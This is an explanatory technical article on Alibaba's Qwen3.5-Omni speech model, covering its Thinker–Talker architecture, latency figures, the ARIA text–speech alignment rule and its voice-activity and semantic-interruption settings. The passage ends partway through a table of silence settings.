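# Real-time voice features of Qwen3.5-Omni: semantic interruption, voice cloning and voice control

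## What Alibaba released and how the model speaks

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba released it on 30 March 2026 as the newest of its Qwen models. It takes in text, images, audio and video, and answers in text or speech. One intended use is live conversation, in which a person talks and a synthetic voice answers with little delay.

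For that use, Alibaba added three features that the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, lacked. Semantic interruption stops the voice when the user wants to take the turn, but not for a cough, an "um" or noise in the room. Voice cloning lets a customer supply 10 to 20 seconds of recorded speech and get answers in a close copy of that voice, with no retraining, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Voice Cloning API Reference*. Voice control lets the user change the voice's volume, speed or emotion by asking aloud. Examples in *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*, Alibaba Cloud's developer guide for live use, include "speak faster" and "speak cheerfully".

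### The release

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the fullest account of the model, names two variants, Plus and the smaller, faster Flash. Two press articles, The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* and Abdullahi's *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba’s Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet* (2026), also mention a third, Light. The technical report has no results for Light, and Alibaba Cloud's *Omni-modal overview*, the company's guide to choosing among its models, lists only Plus and Flash.

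Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni only through an API, which lets developers' software send audio to Alibaba's servers and get audio back. Nobody outside the company can download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. The Decoder noted at the time that this broke with the company's earlier practice. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), when Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni in September 2025, it published the weights of three versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to run, modify and sell them. Outsiders could run that model on their own machines and time each part of it, but they can study Qwen3.5-Omni only by sending it audio and examining what it returns.

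The live version uses a two-way connection that can stay open for up to 120 minutes, with servers in Singapore and Beijing. At launch it was a preview, and Alibaba Cloud did not charge for calls to the model itself. A separate interface takes finished recordings and returns an answer without a live exchange. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) covered a successor in September. Alibaba Cloud now recommends the Qwen3.8 generation for live audio and video conversation, but still recommends Qwen3.5-Omni for spoken answers to uploaded files.

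The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* is inconsistent about how many languages the model can speak. The abstract gives the number as 10, but the body lists 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects, and includes test results for all 29 languages. Alibaba Cloud's documentation has the same total of 36, so the longer list is almost certainly right. The 10 may be left over from Qwen3-Omni, which could speak 10 languages. Qwen3.5-Omni can recognise speech in 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects.

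### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a user asks a three-second question. The sound reaches Alibaba's servers in small pieces while the user is still talking. Software there turns it into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds (ms). A neural network called the audio encoder then condenses every 16 columns into one unit covering 160 ms, so the whole question becomes about 19 units.

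Alibaba has doubled the length of these units with each generation, from 40 ms in Qwen2.5-Omni, the first model of the line (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), to 80 ms in Qwen3-Omni and 160 ms in Qwen3.5-Omni. Longer units let the model process longer recordings. Ten hours of audio, the length that Alibaba advertises, takes 225,000 units of 160 ms, which fits within the 256,000 tokens that the model can hold at one time. At 80 ms per unit, it would take 450,000.

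The units go to the Thinker, a large language model that also receives any text, images or video and generates the text of the answer one token (a word or, often, part of a word) at a time. The encoder and the Thinker process the sound in chunks as it arrives (engineers call this chunked prefilling), so only the last chunk remains to be processed when the user stops talking.

A second network, the Talker, turns the Thinker's output into speech. The Qwen team introduced the pair in March 2025 with Qwen2.5-Omni and compared them to a brain and a mouth. Both are now "mixture-of-experts" networks, in which only a fraction of the parameters is used for each token, which lets a very large model respond quickly enough for conversation. In Qwen3-Omni, the Thinker had 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active at a time, and the Talker had a tenth as many. The team says only that Qwen3.5-Omni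 has "hundreds of billions of parameters".

The Thinker's input to the Talker has changed over the three generations. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker received each text token together with the Thinker's internal representation of it, the list of numbers in which the network encodes meaning. The Qwen team argued that the Talker needs both. The representation carries hints about the tone of what is coming, which the Talker needs to begin a sentence with the right intonation. But words with similar meanings have similar representations even when they sound nothing alike, so the Talker also needs the token to know which word to pronounce. Six months later, in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the team dropped the internal representations of text, saying that they add practically no information to the tokens. This seems at odds with the earlier argument about tone. The change also lets other software,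 such as a safety filter, edit the answer before the Talker speaks it, because plain text now connects the two networks.

Qwen3.5-Omni still uses the later design. Its Talker takes as input the text of the current answer as it is generated, the earlier conversation, and representations of what the user said or showed. According to the Qwen team, this context lets the Talker adjust its rhythm, loudness and emotion as the conversation develops. A new rule called ARIA determines how the Talker mixes text and speech tokens in one sequence, and keeps the speech aligned with the text.

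The Talker's output is a series of speech tokens, codes that each stand for a short slice of sound. One code per slice would be too coarse for a lifelike voice, so the Talker describes every slice, or frame, with several layers of codes. The first layer gives an approximation of the sound, the second encodes what the first got wrong, and each further layer corrects what is still missing. The Talker's main network predicts only the first layer. A small add-on network fills in the others, which takes less computing than running the main network once per layer. (In Qwen3-Omni this add-on had 80 million parameters, against 3 billion for the Talker.)

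Finally, the decoder converts the codes into a sound wave. It uses only the current and earlier frames, so it can play each frame as soon as its codes exist. The decoder in Qwen2.5-Omni worked on blocks of codes and needed the next block as well as the current one, and each block it waited for lengthened the silence before an answer.

### Why the voice can start before the text is finished

To pronounce the first words of an answer, a speaker needs only those words and some idea of where the sentence is going. The Thinker also generates text much faster than anyone talks. With a single user, Flash produces 177 text tokens a second and Plus 57. A minute of English speech is roughly 150 words, or about 200 tokens, which even Plus would produce in less than four seconds. The text therefore stays well ahead of the voice for the whole answer, and the voice doesn't need to wait for the text to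 be complete. The drawback is that the listener hears the opening before the Thinker has finished the answer, so a check on the full text can't catch an early mistake before it is spoken.

The older way to build a voice assistant is to chain separate models. A speech recogniser transcribes the question, a language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. In the simplest version, each model starts only when the one before it has finished, so the delays add up. Engineers can shorten the delay by passing text along sentence by sentence, so a chain can stream too, and the difference in speed is a matter of degree.

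A transcript leaves out the user's tone, laughter, hesitations and background sounds such as a train. Qwen3.5-Omni instead passes the encoded sound to the Thinker, and the Talker also has access to it. The Qwen team gave speech translation as an example of where this matters, because the translation can keep the original speaker's rhythm and vocal colour.

A chain does have one advantage, which is that its recogniser gives the language model text, the input language models handle best. During training, the Qwen team ran into what the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* calls a "substantial gap" between the model's answers to typed questions and its poorer answers to spoken ones. They took pairs of the same question in both forms, had the model answer the typed version, and then trained it to give that answer to the spoken version. They write that this narrowed the gap, but give no figure for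 how much of it is left.

### How long the listener waits

The usual measure of responsiveness is first-packet latency, the time from the end of the input to the first playable piece of the spoken answer. The Qwen team gives the following figures in milliseconds.

| Requests handled at once | Flash, audio input | Flash, video input | Plus, audio input | Plus, video input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235 | 426 | 435 | 651 |
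| 4 | 298 | 891 | 619 | 1,515 |
| 8 | 352 | 1,625 | 955 | 1,980 |

These figures are theoretical, and Alibaba worked them out on its own servers using its own version of vLLM, a program for running language models. The team also warns against comparing the two variants strictly, since it gave them different amounts of hardware. For Flash with one audio request, the published stages add up to about 140 ms of the 235 ms total: 80 ms for the first text token, 56 ms for the Talker's first piece of audio and 3 to 5 ms for the decoder. The team says the stages no longer simply add up because text and speech now share one interleaved sequence, but it doesn't itemise the other 95 ms.

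A caller will wait longer than the latency shown in the table, because the sound has to travel to Singapore or Beijing and back, and the server has to detect that the question is over. In Alibaba Cloud's sample settings, it does so only after 800 ms of silence. If first-packet latency is measured from the end of that pause, as seems likely, a caller using Plus when no one else is using it would hear the first sound about 1.2 seconds after their last word, not counting network delay.

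Qwen3.5-Omni is no quicker than Qwen3-Omni for a single user. The older model's theoretical latency for audio input was 234 ms, about the same as Flash's and well below Plus's. The improvement appears when many people use the service at once. Qwen3-Omni slowed to 728 ms with four requests and 1,172 ms with six, while Flash takes 352 ms with eight. Some of this may come from better hardware, since neither report names the chips. The older model has also been measured outside Alibaba. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial for software engineers, reports that Qwen3-Omni's Thinker, running alone on one Nvidia H200 chip, takes 516 ms to get from audio to text. A separate synthesiser must then produce the speech. The tutorial also lists Qwen2.5-Omni as having no incremental audio output, although Alibaba designed that model for streaming. Both findings are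 reasons to treat latencies in technical reports as best cases.

Once the voice starts, the system must generate speech at least as fast as it plays to avoid gaps. The real-time factor is the computing time divided by the length of the speech produced, so a value under 1 means that speech is generated faster than it plays. The Qwen team reports 0.178 for Flash with one user, so ten seconds of speech take about 1.8 seconds to make. With eight requests at once, the factor rises to 0.257 for Flash and 0.334 for Plus, still well below 1. Because speech is generated faster than it plays, a good part of an answer may already be queued when the user interrupts, and the user's device then has to discard that audio. Alibaba's sample code includes a function that empties the queue.

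The team does not state the length of a frame for the new model, but we can infer it from the same numbers. Flash needs 14.2 ms for each step of speech, in which the Talker and its add-on network produce the codes for one frame. If 14.2 ms is 0.178 of the frame's playing time, the frame lasts about 80 ms. The figures for Plus (14.9 ms and 0.187) give the same result, and 80 ms is also the frame length that the team gave for Qwen3-Omni.

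The new real-time factor therefore also leaves out the Thinker's time, so it isn't directly comparable with the old one. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives a factor of 0.47 for one user, compared with the new 0.178, but the older formula counts the time that the Thinker, Talker and decoder spend on each step. By that formula, Flash would come to about 0.30 and Plus to about 0.45, so Flash is clearly faster than the old model at sustaining a stream of speech and Plus is roughly level with it.

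## ARIA: keeping speech in step with text

The Talker works with text tokens and speech tokens, which run at different rates. Each speech token in Qwen3.5-Omni covers about 80 ms, so a second of speech takes 12.5 of them, whatever the words are. The duration of a text token varies. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) reports an average of 3.32 text tokens per second across about 256,000 English recordings, using the Qwen3 tokenizer. At that rate, the average text token lasts about 0.3 seconds and needs nearly four speech tokens.

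Individual tokens can be far from that average. The word "the" takes perhaps a tenth of a second to say, while the number 7777, read as "seven thousand seven hundred and seventy-seven", takes nearly three seconds. Some tokenizers store 7777 as one token and others use a token for each digit, but either way its four characters need much more sound than the words around them. Other numbers are quick to say for their length. For example, 3,000,000 has nine characters and takes under a second. Tokenizers also break the words of languages that are rare in their training data into many small pieces, each of which lasts only a moment when spoken.

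If the Talker's speech gets out of step with the text, it may drop a word or start the next one too soon. Numbers are also difficult because the pronunciation of the first digit depends on how many digits follow, so the first 7 is read as "seven thousand" in 7777 but "seventy" in 77. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists skipped words, wrong pronunciations and "ambiguous rendering of numbers" as the faults that ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment) is meant to reduce, and attributes them to the mismatch between the text and speech token rates.

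### Earlier ways of matching text and speech

Qwen3-Omni ran text and speech on two parallel tracks. According to The Decoder, it rigidly paired one text token with each speech token. At that rate the Talker receives 12.5 text tokens a second, but speech covers only about 3.3. In a one-minute answer of about 200 text tokens, the Talker would have all the text after 16 seconds, when it has spoken only about 53 tokens. For the remaining 44 seconds it receives no new text and has to keep track of its place in the unspoken text. The Qwen team does not explain how the mismatch leads to errors, but the gap between text received and text spoken is a likely cause.

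Another remedy is to work out the timing in advance. A program called a forced aligner uses a recording and its transcript to mark where each word begins and ends. With those marks, developers can build training sequences in which the sound of each word comes shortly after its text. Bai and colleagues took this approach in *SpeakStream* (2025), a system that speaks while text is still arriving. Its word error rate was about 7% when it received and spoke one word at a time, and 3.38%, its best result, when it had five words of text available for each word it spoke. The best result was about as good as that of a conventional model that receives the whole text before it starts.

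The difficult part of this method is preparing the data. For *Uni-Stream*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) merged word boundaries from three alignment sources and discarded recordings whose transcripts or timings looked unreliable, which left about 40,000 hours of English. The Qwen team trained the Talker of Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 20 million hours of speech in many languages, so this method would need an aligner that works well in all of them.

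The simplest method is to mix text and speech at a fixed ratio. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an Alibaba text-to-speech system that alternates between taking five text tokens and producing 15 speech tokens. When the text runs out, the system produces the rest of the speech without a break. Each speech token lasts 40 ms, so a group of 15 covers 0.6 seconds. Five English text tokens take about 1.5 seconds to say, so the text gets ahead here too. In a 4.8-second sentence with 12 text tokens, only 30 of the 120 speech tokens fall in the mixed part, and the other 90 come after the text has ended.

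Du and colleagues also addressed the uneven length of text tokens by changing the tokenizer so that no token holds more than one Chinese character. A token with several characters could take too long to pronounce. Qwen3.5-Omni instead expanded its tokenizer's vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 tokens. The new tokenizer encodes text 10 to 60% more efficiently in most languages, so the average text token now stands for more sound.

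No single ratio of text to speech suits every sentence. *Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models for Simple Streaming Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024) tested many ratios and found that errors first fell and then rose as the amount of text for each stretch of speech increased. It also measured how far a word's sound is from its text in the sequence, and how often the sound comes first. The errors may follow this pattern because too little text forces the model to start words it has not yet received, while too much leaves each word far from its sound.

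Developers still use fixed ratios because they let speech start quickly. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that alternates one text token with one 160 ms step of audio until the text ends, then continues with audio alone. The voice can start after a single text token.

### The ARIA rule

ARIA puts text and speech tokens in one sequence and limits how much speech may appear by any given point. The number of speech tokens so far, divided by the number of text tokens so far, must not exceed the same ratio for the whole item (one complete piece of text with its speech). If *t* and *s* are the text and speech tokens up to some point, and *T* and *S* are the totals for the item, then at every point:

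*s* / *t* ≤ *S* / *T*

For example, an item with 12 text tokens and 60 speech tokens, which last 4.8 seconds, has an overall ratio of 60 / 12 = 5. After three text tokens, at most 15 speech tokens may have appeared, and after four, at most 20. Before the first text token the limit is zero, so every sequence starts with text. The first text token allows up to five speech tokens, or 0.4 seconds of sound, so the rule adds very little delay at the start.

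An item may also contain a long number, as in "The repair on the car will cost about 7777". If each word and each digit is one text token, and the eight words need three speech tokens each while the four digits need nine each on average, the total is again 60 speech tokens. "7777 is what the repair on the car cost" has the same totals with the number at the start. The table compares ARIA's limit with the speech needed to pronounce the text that has arrived.

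| Text tokens so far | Most speech tokens that ARIA allows | Needed if the number comes last | Needed if the number comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 36 |
| 8 | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| 10 | 50 | 42 | 54 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A fixed mix of one text token to five speech tokens would have the right overall ratio for both sentences, but it would make the Talker produce exactly the number of speech tokens in the second column. When the number comes last, the Talker would have to produce 40 speech tokens by the end of the eight words, which need only 24. It would fill the other 16, about 1.3 seconds, with silence, drawn-out words or the beginning of a number it has not yet received. Under ARIA, 40 is a maximum, so the Talker can stop at 24 speech tokens, receive all four digits and then pronounce the number as a whole.

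When the number comes first, its four text tokens allow only 20 speech tokens, but saying "seven thousand seven hundred and seventy-seven" takes 36. To finish the number, the Talker has to take in four more text tokens, "is what the repair", which raise the limit to 40. The text is then a few words ahead of the voice, but the Talker still has all the digits it needs. Putting all the speech tokens for each word straight after its text would break the limit here, because 36 speech tokens would follow four text tokens, a ratio of 9.

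The rule limits how far speech can get ahead of text, but not the reverse, so all 12 text tokens could come before all 60 speech tokens. The Qwen team considers this an advantage because the Talker can receive any amount of text and then continue with speech. This is consistent with *SpeakStream*, which found fewer errors when more text was available.

Because the limit comes from the item itself, it also adjusts to the language. Suppose a language needs ten text tokens for each second of speech. At 25 speech tokens a second, as in CosyVoice 2, each text token corresponds to 2.5 speech tokens. A fixed mix of five text tokens to 15 speech tokens supplies three per text token, so the speech would gradually get ahead of the text. ARIA would set the limit at 2.5. The Qwen team mentions languages that need many text tokens for little speech as one reason for the design.

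But the rule only counts tokens, without checking which words they belong to. In the sentence that ends with the number, it allows 20 speech tokens after four words that need only 12. So the Talker could still start speaking a word before receiving that word's text, and only its training can prevent this.

The rule also permits most of the older schedules. If Qwen3-Omni's 1:1 pairs were placed in a single sequence, the example's ratio would stay at 1 until the text ran out, then rise to 5 at the end, never exceeding the limit. CosyVoice 2's mix also satisfies the rule for this sentence. The rule alone therefore can't explain why ARIA should work better than the design it replaced. Any improvement must come from the single sequence or from the particular mixtures of text and speech that the Talker learned within the limit, and the Qwen team has not described those mixtures.

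### How the rule works during a live answer

In training, the developers have the complete text and recording, so they can count the tokens in both and calculate the ratio. During a live answer, neither total exists yet, because the Thinker is still generating text and the number of speech tokens depends on how quickly the Talker speaks. The Qwen team writes that ARIA aligns text and speech while the model is answering ("during streaming decoding"), but does not explain which ratio the model uses then.

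The rule may only shape the training sequences, from which the Talker learns when to take in more text. CosyVoice 2 has a similar mechanism, in which the model produces a special "filling token" to show that the next batch of text is due. Alternatively, Alibaba's software could estimate the ratio from the language and the voice, and correct the estimate during the answer. Without the weights, outsiders can't check which of these it does, if either.

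If the voice gets ahead of its text, the cause is probably the order in which the Talker takes in the tokens. A shortage of text is unlikely, since the Thinker generates text much faster than the voice speaks it.

### Does ARIA reduce errors?

The Qwen team has not published the most direct test of ARIA, which would be to train the same model twice, once with ARIA and once with the older two-track design, and compare the errors.

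Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison of two other methods. They trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter speech model on about 10,000 hours of speech. One version mixed five text tokens with six speech frames, each lasting 133 ms, and the other used word timings from aligners. On a standard English test, the fixed mix had a word error rate of 7.67%, against 3.54% for the aligned version, so how a model mixes text and speech can make a large difference.

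Much of that difference came from extra speech after the end of the text, however, rather than from skipped words. Of the 39 recordings in which the fixed-ratio version got more than half the words wrong, 29 contained the complete text followed by extra speech. Shi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the aligned version learned to stop after each small group of words, while the fixed-ratio version had only one stop signal, often long after the last text had arrived. ARIA's published rule doesn't mark the ends of words either, so there is no reason to expect the same improvement from it.

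For Qwen3.5-Omni itself, the nearest evidence is its score on SEED-TTS, a test in which a model reads sentences aloud in a voice copied from a short sample. A speech recogniser then transcribes the result, and the word error rate shows how much of the text came through. These are the Qwen team's figures for four of Alibaba's systems:

| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.99% | 1.26% |
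| Qwen3-Omni | 1.07% | 1.39% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.71% | 1.45% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.45% | 2.57% |

Qwen3.5-Omni makes 8 fewer errors per 10,000 words than Qwen3-Omni in Chinese and 13 fewer in English. There was little room to improve, since Shi and colleagues measured an error rate of 2.14% when they ran human recordings from the English test through a recogniser, which is higher than the rate for either Qwen model. At error rates this low, some of the errors probably come from the recogniser, or from speakers who are harder to transcribe than a clear synthetic voice.

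The score can't show how much ARIA contributed, because the Qwen team changed many other things at the same time. The whole model became several times larger, the text tokenizer changed, and the Talker got a new architecture and a training programme that included human judgements of which recordings sounded better. In discussing the result, the team credits the early training and the later work with human preferences, and does not mention ARIA.

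Alibaba's own speech researchers warn against this kind of comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) review the company's text-to-speech systems in *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* and decline to attribute differences between papers to any one change. In one of their examples, from tests on CosyVoice 2, replacing the method that turns sound into speech tokens cut the English error rate from 3.81% to 2.57%. That drop is more than nine times the difference between the two Qwen models, and it had nothing to do with how the system mixed text and speech.

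SEED-TTS may also be a poor test of ARIA's effect, because a sentence to be read aloud exists in full from the start, and the Qwen team does not state whether it fed the text to the Talker bit by bit, as in a conversation. Chen and colleagues write that in the CosyVoice 2 tests, streaming made little difference on ordinary sentences but mattered more on a set of hard ones. The Decoder reports that, at launch, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had a word error rate of 6.24% on the hard set. The best of the three rivals with a published figure, OpenAI's GPT-Audio, had 8.19%. Alibaba's comparison left out Qwen3-Omni, so it does not show whether the new design improved on the old one.

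The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compares the two models on a task in which a voice recorded in one language speaks another. The new model made fewer errors in 11 of 12 language pairs, and for Korean voices speaking Japanese the error rate fell from 4.24% to 2.16%. This fits the claim that ARIA handles different languages better, but a larger model with more multilingual training could have made the same gains without ARIA.

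### Which voice features depend on ARIA?

The introduction to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists ARIA among five technical upgrades, which also include a new architecture, longer context and wider language training. It then presents semantic interruption, voice cloning and voice control as "enabled by these technical advances", a phrase that does not tie any of the three features to ARIA in particular.

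The more detailed passages attribute the features to different mechanisms. Voice cloning and voice control come from a separate prompt that tells the Talker what kind of voice to produce. Semantic interruption comes from the model's ability to recognise whether the user means to take the turn. The team credits ARIA with stability and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The Decoder's account of the launch also separates ARIA from the three features, linking it instead to the problems of dropped words, mispronunciations and garbled numbers.

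Alibaba's earlier work also shows that cloning and voice control don't need ARIA. In 2024, CosyVoice 2 could already copy a voice from a sample and follow written instructions about emotion and speaking rate, using its fixed mix of five text tokens to 15 speech tokens. Both versions that Shi and colleagues compared could also clone voices. Their speaker similarity scores were almost the same, 0.720 for the fixed ratio and 0.712 for the aligned version, even though one made more than twice as many word errors as the other.

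ARIA can still affect how clearly a cloned or adjusted voice speaks, because the Talker uses it for every voice. Speed control is most closely connected to ARIA. If a user asks for slower speech and the 4.8-second sentence takes 7.2 seconds, its 12 text tokens need 90 speech tokens instead of 60, and the ratio rises from 5 to 7.5. ARIA's limit rises with it, while a fixed ratio would not change. The request for slower speech has to reach the Talker another way, since ARIA only arranges tokens and has no speed setting.

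ARIA deals only with the speech the model produces, so it is not involved in semantic interruption. To decide whether a cough or a "wait" should stop its voice, the model has to interpret the user's audio.

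## Semantic interruption: deciding when a sound should stop the model

A voice assistant has to judge when a user has finished talking, so that it can answer. Someone who pauses to remember a name hasn't finished. The assistant also has to judge whether a sound the user makes while it is speaking is an attempt to interrupt, so that it can stop. Someone who murmurs "right" during a long explanation usually doesn't want it to end. A system can be good at one of these judgements and poor at the other.

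Alibaba advertises semantic interruption as a way to decide when the model should stop speaking. The setting that turns it on also affects how the system judges that the user has finished speaking, and Alibaba's descriptions of the setting don't distinguish between the two.

### How people take turns

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation*, timed the answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap before an answer was about 200 ms, with averages for each language ranging from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. Yet people need about 600 ms to prepare even a single word, as Levinson and Torreira point out in *Timing in Turn-Taking and Its Implications for Processing Models of Language* (2015). Listeners must therefore use grammar, meaning and intonation to predict when the speaker will finish, and plan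 their answer before then. A machine that waits for silence before it begins to respond often starts when a person would already be answering.

Listeners make sounds during someone else's turn. A backchannel is a short sound such as "uh-huh" that shows attention and leaves the turn with the speaker. An interruption is an attempt to take the turn before the speaker has given it up. Length and loudness don't reliably separate them, since an interrupting "no" is shorter than "uh-huh" and people can say either softly.

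In a full-duplex conversation, each side listens and speaks at the same time and can change what it is saying in response to what it hears. Qwen3.5-Omni's live service does only part of this. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime Python SDK* describes two alternating states, one for input and one for the response. The user's device can keep sending sound during a response, but the only effect the reference describes is stopping the response. This scheme gives the model no way to say "uh-huh" while the user talks, or to rephrase a sentence because the user sounds puzzled. Alibaba Cloud describes the later Qwen3.8 model as duplex.

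### Why acoustic detection stops for the wrong sounds

Voice activity detection (VAD) software marks where speech starts and stops. An acoustic detector scores each short slice of sound for how much it resembles speech. It reports that someone has started talking when the score rises above a threshold, and that they have stopped when the score stays below the threshold for long enough. The simplest detectors use volume alone, and OpenAI's *Server events* describes the acoustic mode of OpenAI's voice service this way. Alibaba says only that its detector uses "acoustic features".

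A cough is loud and sudden, so a detector based on volume will mistake it for speech. A detector trained on recordings of speech and noise can learn to reject coughs, but it will still correctly classify "uh-huh" as speech. If the system treats all speech as a request to stop, it will stop by mistake for "uh-huh", a television, or two other people talking in the room.

The model's own voice can also interrupt it. If the voice plays through a loudspeaker, the microphone picks it up and sends it back to the server, where the detector finds clear speech and stops the response. Alibaba Cloud therefore recommends headphones for its live examples. Its *Python SDK* already gave that advice on 15 March 2026, two weeks before Qwen3.5-Omni came out, and the current version still does.

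A filter for meaningless sounds gives little protection against echo, because an echo of the model's answer consists of complete, sensible sentences. The usual remedy is echo cancellation, in which software on the user's device estimates how the loudspeaker signal will sound at the microphone and subtracts that estimate from the microphone's input. Alibaba Cloud's current developer guide recommends the WebRTC connection method for browsers partly because it has echo cancellation built in. Developers who use the basic WebSocket connection, as most of the company's examples do, have to add echo cancellation themselves.

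### The settings that Alibaba offers

Developers choose between two kinds of detection for Qwen3.5-Omni. The default, `server_vad`, is acoustic. The alternative, `semantic_vad`, detects the end of speech "based on semantic validity", which means judging whether the sounds amount to meaningful speech, and filters out backchannels and background noise. These are the main settings in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime client events*:

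| Setting | Default | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | `server_vad` | `server_vad` or `semantic_vad` | Chooses acoustic or semantic detection |
| Threshold | 0.5 | −1 to 1 | Lower values pick up fainter speech, and more noise |
| Silence | 800 ms | 200 to 6,000 ms | How long a pause must last before the model answers |
| Idle timeout | None given | 5,000 to 30,000 ms | Makes the model speak first if the user stays silent; works only with `server_vad` |

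The default detection type is acoustic, so developers must select the semantic mode explicitly. One of Alibaba Cloud's Java examples for Qwen3.5-Omni enables detection without choosing a type. A Python example in the same guide selects `semantic_vad`, and a comment in the code recommends it for this model. The idle timeout isn't available in semantic mode, so the model can't use it to prompt a user who has gone quiet.

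Alibaba's documentation is inconsistent about the threshold. The *Qwen-Omni Python SDK* page on Qwen Cloud, another of the company's developer sites, gives the default as 0.2, and the Python example sets the threshold to 0.1 for both kinds of detection. An application that relies on the default could therefore behave differently than its developer expects.

OpenAI's voice service also has a mode called `semantic_vad`, but OpenAI describes it only as a way to detect the end of the user's turn. A separate model estimates from the user's words how likely it is that they have finished, and the service waits longer when this is less likely, such as when the user trails off with "uhhm". OpenAI notes that this can make conversation more natural but may add delay. Alibaba does not describe a variable wait. Its semantic mode accepts the same fixed silence setting as its acoustic mode, and the Python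 example uses 900 ms for both.

The English and Chinese guides also describe the feature differently. The English guide says it avoids interruptions from "filler sounds", which normally means the "um" of a speaker who wants to keep the turn. Alibaba Cloud's Chinese guide uses a word for sounds of agreement (附和聲), or backchannels. The Chinese wording makes more sense, since a person who is only listening has little reason to say "um", and an "um" during the model's answer may well mean that the user is about to speak. Alibaba treats fillers and backchannels alike in at least one other product, a related family of voice models. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio-Realtime client events*, "um" and "uh" neither start a turn nor stop playback in those models.

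### When the semantic mode arrived

On 31 March 2026, the day after the release, Alibaba Cloud's developer guide listed semantic interruption among the model's improvements. Its sample code included a comment that the detection type "must be set to server_vad". Alibaba Cloud's *Client Events*, the list of settings published on the same date, listed no other option.

Alibaba seems to have documented the second mode, `semantic_vad`, between April and September 2026. The mode appears on the undated Qwen Cloud page, which requires version 1.25.17 of Alibaba's Python software kit. The kit's entry on the package-tracking site DepScope, *dashscope*, shows that this version was already out on 16 April, which suggests a date early in that period. An earlier version of the page, from Qwen, requires only version 1.23.9 and fixes the type at `server_vad`. The Qwen Cloud page also limits the semantic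 mode to Qwen3.5-Omni, so Alibaba probably wrote it before Qwen3.8 appeared in September.

It is less clear what users got at launch. The Qwen team said, according to The Decoder, that all the new voice features were available through the live API. Alibaba may at first have applied the semantic filter inside `server_vad`, which it now describes as acoustic, or the model may have had the ability before developers could turn it on. Either way, anyone who followed the documentation to test interruptions in the first weeks was using a mode that Alibaba no longer presents as semantic.

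### What happens during an interruption

Suppose the model is reading out a recipe and the user says, "Wait, I don't eat eggs." With detection switched on, the exchange between the user's device and Alibaba's server goes like this:

1. The device has been sending sound from the microphone all along, in pieces of about 100 ms.
2. The server detects speech and sends the device a message called `speech_started`, which includes the time at which the speech began.
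3. The server stops the current response and goes back to taking input.
4. The device throws away any of the old answer that it has received but not yet played, and ignores pieces that are still arriving.
5. The user finishes. After 800 ms of silence, the server sends `speech_stopped`, closes the recording and adds it to the conversation as a new message.
6. The server starts a new response, and the device plays it.

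When the user interrupts, the device may have a lot of unplayed speech to discard. By a cautious estimate, Plus needs 0.45 seconds of computing per second of speech, so it can generate about 4.4 seconds of speech during two seconds of playback. If the server sends speech as soon as it is generated, and the user says "wait" two seconds into playback, about 2.4 seconds of speech are still waiting on the device. Unless the device discards them, the voice continues for that long after the server has stopped, and the user will conclude that the interruption failed.

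Alibaba Cloud's examples don't all handle this correctly. The Java code empties the queue when `speech_started` arrives. The Python code that selects `semantic_vad` sends the server a request to cancel the response, but never calls its own function for emptying the queue. If a developer copied it, the voice would keep talking over the user until the queue ran out.

The order of events also limits how the semantic mode can work. Both examples treat `speech_started` as an interruption, so if the server sent that message for every "uh-huh", the Java code would silence the voice before the semantic filter could help. For the filter to work with this code, the server has to hold the message back until it has decided that the sound matters. Alibaba's documentation does not explain whether it does. According to Qwen's event reference, `speech_started` may also be sent each time sound arrives, before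 any speech has been detected, which is a reason to hesitate before stopping the voice on this message alone.

Holding the message back adds a delay, because the system must first hear enough of the sound to judge it. An "uh-huh" lasts perhaps 400 ms. If the system waits that long and the Thinker then takes as long to decide as it does to start an answer (162 ms in Plus), the voice would continue for more than half a second after the user began a real interruption. The acoustic mode can stop sooner because it doesn't have to interpret what the user said.

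The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* attributes semantic interruption to "native turn-taking intent recognition" but does not describe the mechanism. "Native" suggests that the model itself decides whether a sound should stop it, whereas OpenAI uses a separate turn-detection model. The report's account of training doesn't settle whether Qwen3.5-Omni works this way. The last stage of the Thinker's training covers multi-turn conversation, and the report says it addresses accidental language switching, drifting out of character and forgetting instructions. The description of that stage doesn't mention backchannels or interruptions.

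### The delay before an answer

With the default settings, Plus starts to respond about 1.2 seconds after the user stops speaking (800 ms of silence plus 435 ms to the first sound), excluding network delay. That is roughly six times the average gap between human speakers.

The silence setting has more influence on the total than the choice of model:

| Silence setting | Wait with Flash | Wait with Plus |
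|---|---|---|
| 200 ms (minimum) | 435 ms | 635 ms |
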